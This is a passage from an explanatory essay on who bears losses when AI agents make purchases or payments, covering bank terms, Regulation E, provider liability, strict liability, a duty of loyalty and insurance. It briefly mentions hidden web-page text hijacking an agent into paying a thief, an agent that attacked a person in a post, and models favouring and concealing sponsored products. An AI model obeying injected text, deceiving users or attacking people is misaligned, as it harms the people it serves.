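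A second lawsuit may test a closer case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes an artist named Sahni who, unlike Allen, began with a photograph he had taken himself. He used an AI tool to make it look like a Van Gogh, and the office refused to register the result because the tool had generated its expressive visual elements.

Even if Allen loses his copyright case, he is still responsible for how he used the picture. He decided to enter it in the competition, and if it had defamed someone, he couldn't have excused himself by saying that Midjourney drew it. Similarly, on the Copyright Office's view, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh probably couldn't claim copyright in the post, but would still have to answer for leaving the agent running. Because copyright rewards a creative contribution, the law can require a substantial one, but a person can be responsible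 for harm through carelessness alone.

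## Who bears the loss when the agent gets it wrong

Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or pay compensation, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A careful employer still has to pay when its delivery driver negligently hits a customer's gate, and a bank may have to refund a theft it could not have stopped. Lawmakers may make a party liable because it can prevent similar losses in future or afford them more easily. Deciding that a parent is partly to blame for a bad booking therefore doesn't settle whether the parent should lose 4,800 dollars.

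Five parties could bear the loss from the double room beside the container port.

| Party | What it could have done | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Stated the number of beds, or checked the room before the agent paid | May not know which details agents overlook |
| Agent provider | Compared the room with the request and the calendar before paying | Can't detect a wish that appears nowhere |
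| Merchant (the hotel) | Asked how many people were coming, or allowed a day to cancel | Doesn't see the family's request |
| Platform (the travel site) | Shown beds and cancellation terms in a form software can read reliably | Doesn't control what the agent does with them |
| Bank | Held an unusual payment until the customer confirmed it | Sees a payee and an amount, but no beds |

The provider had the best chance to prevent this mistake because its software had both the request and the details of the room. The bank had one of the worst chances, but customers may still turn to it first. In its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association, an American banking lobby, expects many people to seek compensation from their bank when an agent's purchase goes wrong.

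### What the banks did in autumn 2026

American banks first tried to stop outside AI agents from moving customers' money. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said in one week in October that they would not allow it, though authorized services could still read balances (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, dozens of times a week. Bank of America said it would keep its restriction until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

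The banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them about 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is a reason not to treat the restrictions purely as consumer protection, though the banks' worries about liability may still be sincere.

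Banks can't reliably block an agent that logs in as the customer with the customer's password. Speakers at a banking conference in June said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Several banks therefore also changed their contracts to cover agents they fail to block.

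The user agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November gives customers especially broad responsibility for what agents do. Citi cautions customers against using third-party agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorized by the customer, along with anything a stranger does with a leaked login. Customers are responsible when an agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an action was authorized, even if the action conflicts with what the customer told the agent.

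Citi's definition of an agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action on a customer's instructions, which could cover an ordinary budgeting app. The new terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Other banks chose milder wording. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, lets the bank treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* introduces similar terms on 14 January 2027. Truist may then treat an agent's instructions as authorized, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes the login or tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Citi's section on agents does not include an end point of this kind.

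PNC and Citizens are among the banks that changed their terms, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Both already had strict rules about sharing a login. Under an earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, customers who shared a login were responsible for any transfer the other party made, even if it exceeded what the customer had authorized. PNC's terms for the payment service Zelle had forbidden customers to share their login with anyone acting for them, except in situations such as legal guardianship.

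Banks have long had similar rules for human helpers. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), customers authorize everything their delegate does, including transactions they "did not want or intend", unless the law provides otherwise. But a human delegate gets a separate username and password, and the bank may offer tools that limit what the delegate can do. The bank also ends the delegate's authority after it receives reliable written notice that the customer has died or lost capacity. A customer who gives an agent their own password takes on similar liability without these controls.

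Regulators privately welcomed the limits on access, Albu reports, although the Federal Reserve declined to comment. Officials thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorize software and who is liable when it goes wrong. By December, regulators were looking at whether the banks' liability policies were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Regulators can consistently welcome the limits and question the contracts, because blocking a bad payment prevents a loss, while processing it and charging the customer only decides who bears the loss.

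### The rule on unauthorized transfers

The banks' terms must comply with the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. These cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, but not from business accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

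A customer whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and generally at most $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there may be no limit on their losses from later unauthorized transfers.

This protection does not cover transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that customers may be liable for their AI agents' mistakes in the same way.

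Nobody yet knows whether the exception covers AI agents. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. A court could decide that the customer gave access to the company that provides the agent. This would be easier to argue if the company stored the password or ran the browser on its own servers. If the agent runs on the customer's computer and the company never receives the login, a court might instead treat the agent as the customer's tool, much as the Ninth Circuit did when it held that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

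A bank can't settle this question by contract, because the Act doesn't let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. Citi's agreement therefore can't authorize a transfer that Regulation E treats as unauthorized. In court, the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Regulation E also requires banks to investigate errors that customers report, which is hard to reconcile with Citi's disclaimer. Still, customers who read in the terms that every loss is theirs may never complain.

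### A hijacking, a misreading and a vague request

Suppose a parent lets an agent pay from their bank account, and hidden text on a web page makes it send $4,800 to a thief. If the law treats the agent's provider as a person the parent gave access to, the exception for such people could leave the parent with the whole loss. If the law treats the agent as the parent's tool, the parent can argue that the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent. The thief had no authority and the parent never gave him access, so on this argument the bank would have to refund most or all of the money. The bank could reply that it received a valid instruction from the parent's own software. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has settled which is right.

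The parent's case is stronger if the thief steals the login from the agent's provider and uses it himself, because the parent gave the login to the provider, not to the thief. Under the official commentary, a customer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, also doesn't increase their liability. Citi's rule on leaked logins therefore looks especially open to challenge.

In the second case, the parent clearly tells the agent to pay a hotel deposit of 480 dollars, but it sends 4,800. If the provider counts as a person given access, it has exceeded its authority and the parent is liable. If the agent is a tool, the parent has made a mistaken payment, not an unauthorized one. Either way, the bank probably owes nothing, though the hotel would normally have to return the extra 4,320 dollars. To recover from the bank, the parent would have to show that the provider initiated the transfer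 and that the parent never gave the provider access.

Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

In the third case, a vague request led the agent to book the double room by the port. The parent authorized a holiday purchase and the family gets a room, so the payment is very unlikely to count as unauthorized, however badly the agent chose. The banks' new terms change little in this case or in the case of the misread deposit. They matter most when a third party has interfered.

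If a family pays by credit card, a different federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to 50 dollars. Whether the use was unauthorized depends on whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The card networks voluntarily go further. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized transactions and can dispute some other charges, and merchants' fees help cover the cost. But a dispute over the double room would probably fail, because the hotel supplied what the agent ordered.

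An agent told to find the lowest price might also give up these protections without the user realising. The association expects some agents to use new payment systems outside the card networks, such as stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value), because they may cost less. A 2 per cent saving on a 4,800-dollar booking would leave the family 96 dollars better off. But if they also lost the ability to recover the full price, they would be worse off on average whenever the chance of needing to recover it was above 2 per cent.

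### Claims against the provider

If the bank owes nothing, the family may try to recover the money from the company behind the agent. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis of the possible claims. The family could argue that the company was negligent, that the product was defective, or that the company failed to warn them about the agent's limitations. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI under a product liability theory. Companies can agree among themselves who will pay for an agent's mistakes, but their agreement doesn't bind consumers.

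Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation. A family suing over the double room would still have to prove its claim, and the provider could still argue that the request was vague.

AB 316 applies to users as well as companies. If the family's agent floods a small hotel with bookings and the hotel sues, the family can't use the defence that the agent acted on its own. The law is less useful against a bank, because the bank's defence is that the customer authorized the payment.

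### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Economists who study law often recommend placing a loss on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose agents send one payment in 1,000 to the wrong place and each mistake costs 2,000 dollars. Without any checks, the average loss is 2 dollars per payment. If a check costs $k$ and stops a share $q$ of the mistakes, the total cost per payment is

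$$T=k+2(1-q).$$

| Check | Cost | Mistakes stopped | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| User reads every payment | $0.50 | 50% | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Provider uses a second model | $0.05 | 60% | $0.80 | $0.85 |
| Bank confirms payments to new recipients | $0.20 | 80% | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Provider and bank both check | $0.25 | 92% | $0.16 | $0.41 |

These figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two checks miss mistakes independently, but they show why it matters who bears the loss under the banks' terms. If the user bears every loss and the companies do nothing, the user's best option is to read every payment, for a total of $1.50. If the bank bears the loss, it has a reason to add a check that lowers the total to 60 cents. In the controlled test of coding agents, automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than people did,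 which is real evidence against relying on the user's approval.

The main objection is that the party who can prevent a mistake most cheaply varies with the mistake. A bank can notice a large transfer to an unknown account, but it can't notice that a holiday booking is missing a bed. Courts would need evidence of what prevention would have cost each party, and a lawsuit over one holiday could cost more than the holiday itself.

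Placing the whole loss on one party can also remove another's reason to help prevent it. In the example, the provider could spend five cents on a check that saves the bank another 24 cents, but the provider would gain nothing. The bank could pay the provider to add the check. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests a broader solution: banks, merchants and developers could agree on private rules like those of the card networks.

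Lawmakers could avoid many of these disputes by setting a rule for each kind of mistake. The bank and the provider could share losses from hijacking, since each can stop some attacks. The provider could pay when its agent doesn't follow a clear instruction. The user could bear the loss when the agent couldn't have inferred what they wanted, as when a parent never mentions a fear of heights and gets a room on the twentieth floor.

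### Strict liability for the provider

Under strict liability, the provider would pay for its agent's mistakes even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The user would not have to find out what went wrong inside the system. This helps because different companies may have trained the model, hosted it and built the agent around it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that few of them leave traceable evidence of what they contributed.

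However, strict liability would also make the provider pay for errors caused by vague requests. Suppose one holiday booking in 100 goes wrong and costs 1,500 dollars to put right. The provider would have to add about 15 dollars to the price of each booking, and users who write careful requests would pay for those who don't. The provider might also make its agent ask the user about everything. Limiting strict liability to breaches of clear instructions would help, and signed mandates could provide some of the evidence of what those instructions were.

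Strict liability also works only if there is a provider that can pay. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have nobody to sue. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. But they cover only injury and damage to property or data, so they wouldn't compensate a family that had only lost money.

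### A duty of loyalty

A financial adviser must put the client's interests first, and the law could require the same of AI agents. But Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't fulfil any of the four duties that human agents owe under American law: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

An AI agent can't give the user undivided loyalty, because other parties shape its behaviour through training and through instructions the user never sees. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when the instructions prompted them to. Models also concealed the sponsorship. Disclosure requires an agent to report accurately what it did and why, but models don't have reliable access to their own reasoning. There is no agreed professional standard of care for AI agents. Obedience means following lawful instructions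 and refusing unlawful ones, and agents often fail at both.

The threat of liability can't deter an AI agent either. A human adviser who steals from a client can lose money, reputation and freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that AI agents fit the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

These are good reasons not to place the duty on the program, but they don't rule out placing it on the provider. The provider is a company with assets and a reputation, and it decides whether to accept commissions. Cheong and colleagues themselves recommend new legal rules to divide responsibility among the companies involved. If a hotel paid the provider to promote its double rooms, a duty of loyalty could require the provider to hand over the commission, as a disloyal human agent must.

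The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that it covers only some losses. An agent that books the port hotel because it misread "by the sea" has not favoured anyone over the family. The family would have to rely on a duty of care, which requires a standard for how well a competent agent reads a request. Disloyalty is also hard to prove when it consists of leaving a cheaper hotel off the list.

### Insurance

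Insurance would pay the family without anyone first having to settle who was at fault. Card networks' fraud protection already works somewhat like this, partly funded by merchants' fees. A provider could buy similar cover for its users, and an insurer could charge less for agents that rarely make mistakes.

Insured users might take less care, though the insurer could reduce this by making them pay the first 100 dollars of each loss. A more serious objection is that many users rely on the same few models, so their losses may come all at once. Suppose 100,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing 2,000 dollars in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, give or take 10 or 20, costing around 200,000 dollars in total. If instead a single flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of affecting everyone, the average cost is the same, but in a year when that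 happens the insurer owes 200 million dollars. Premiums based on the average would fall far short of that, so an insurer would have to hold much larger reserves or limit what it pays for any one flaw.
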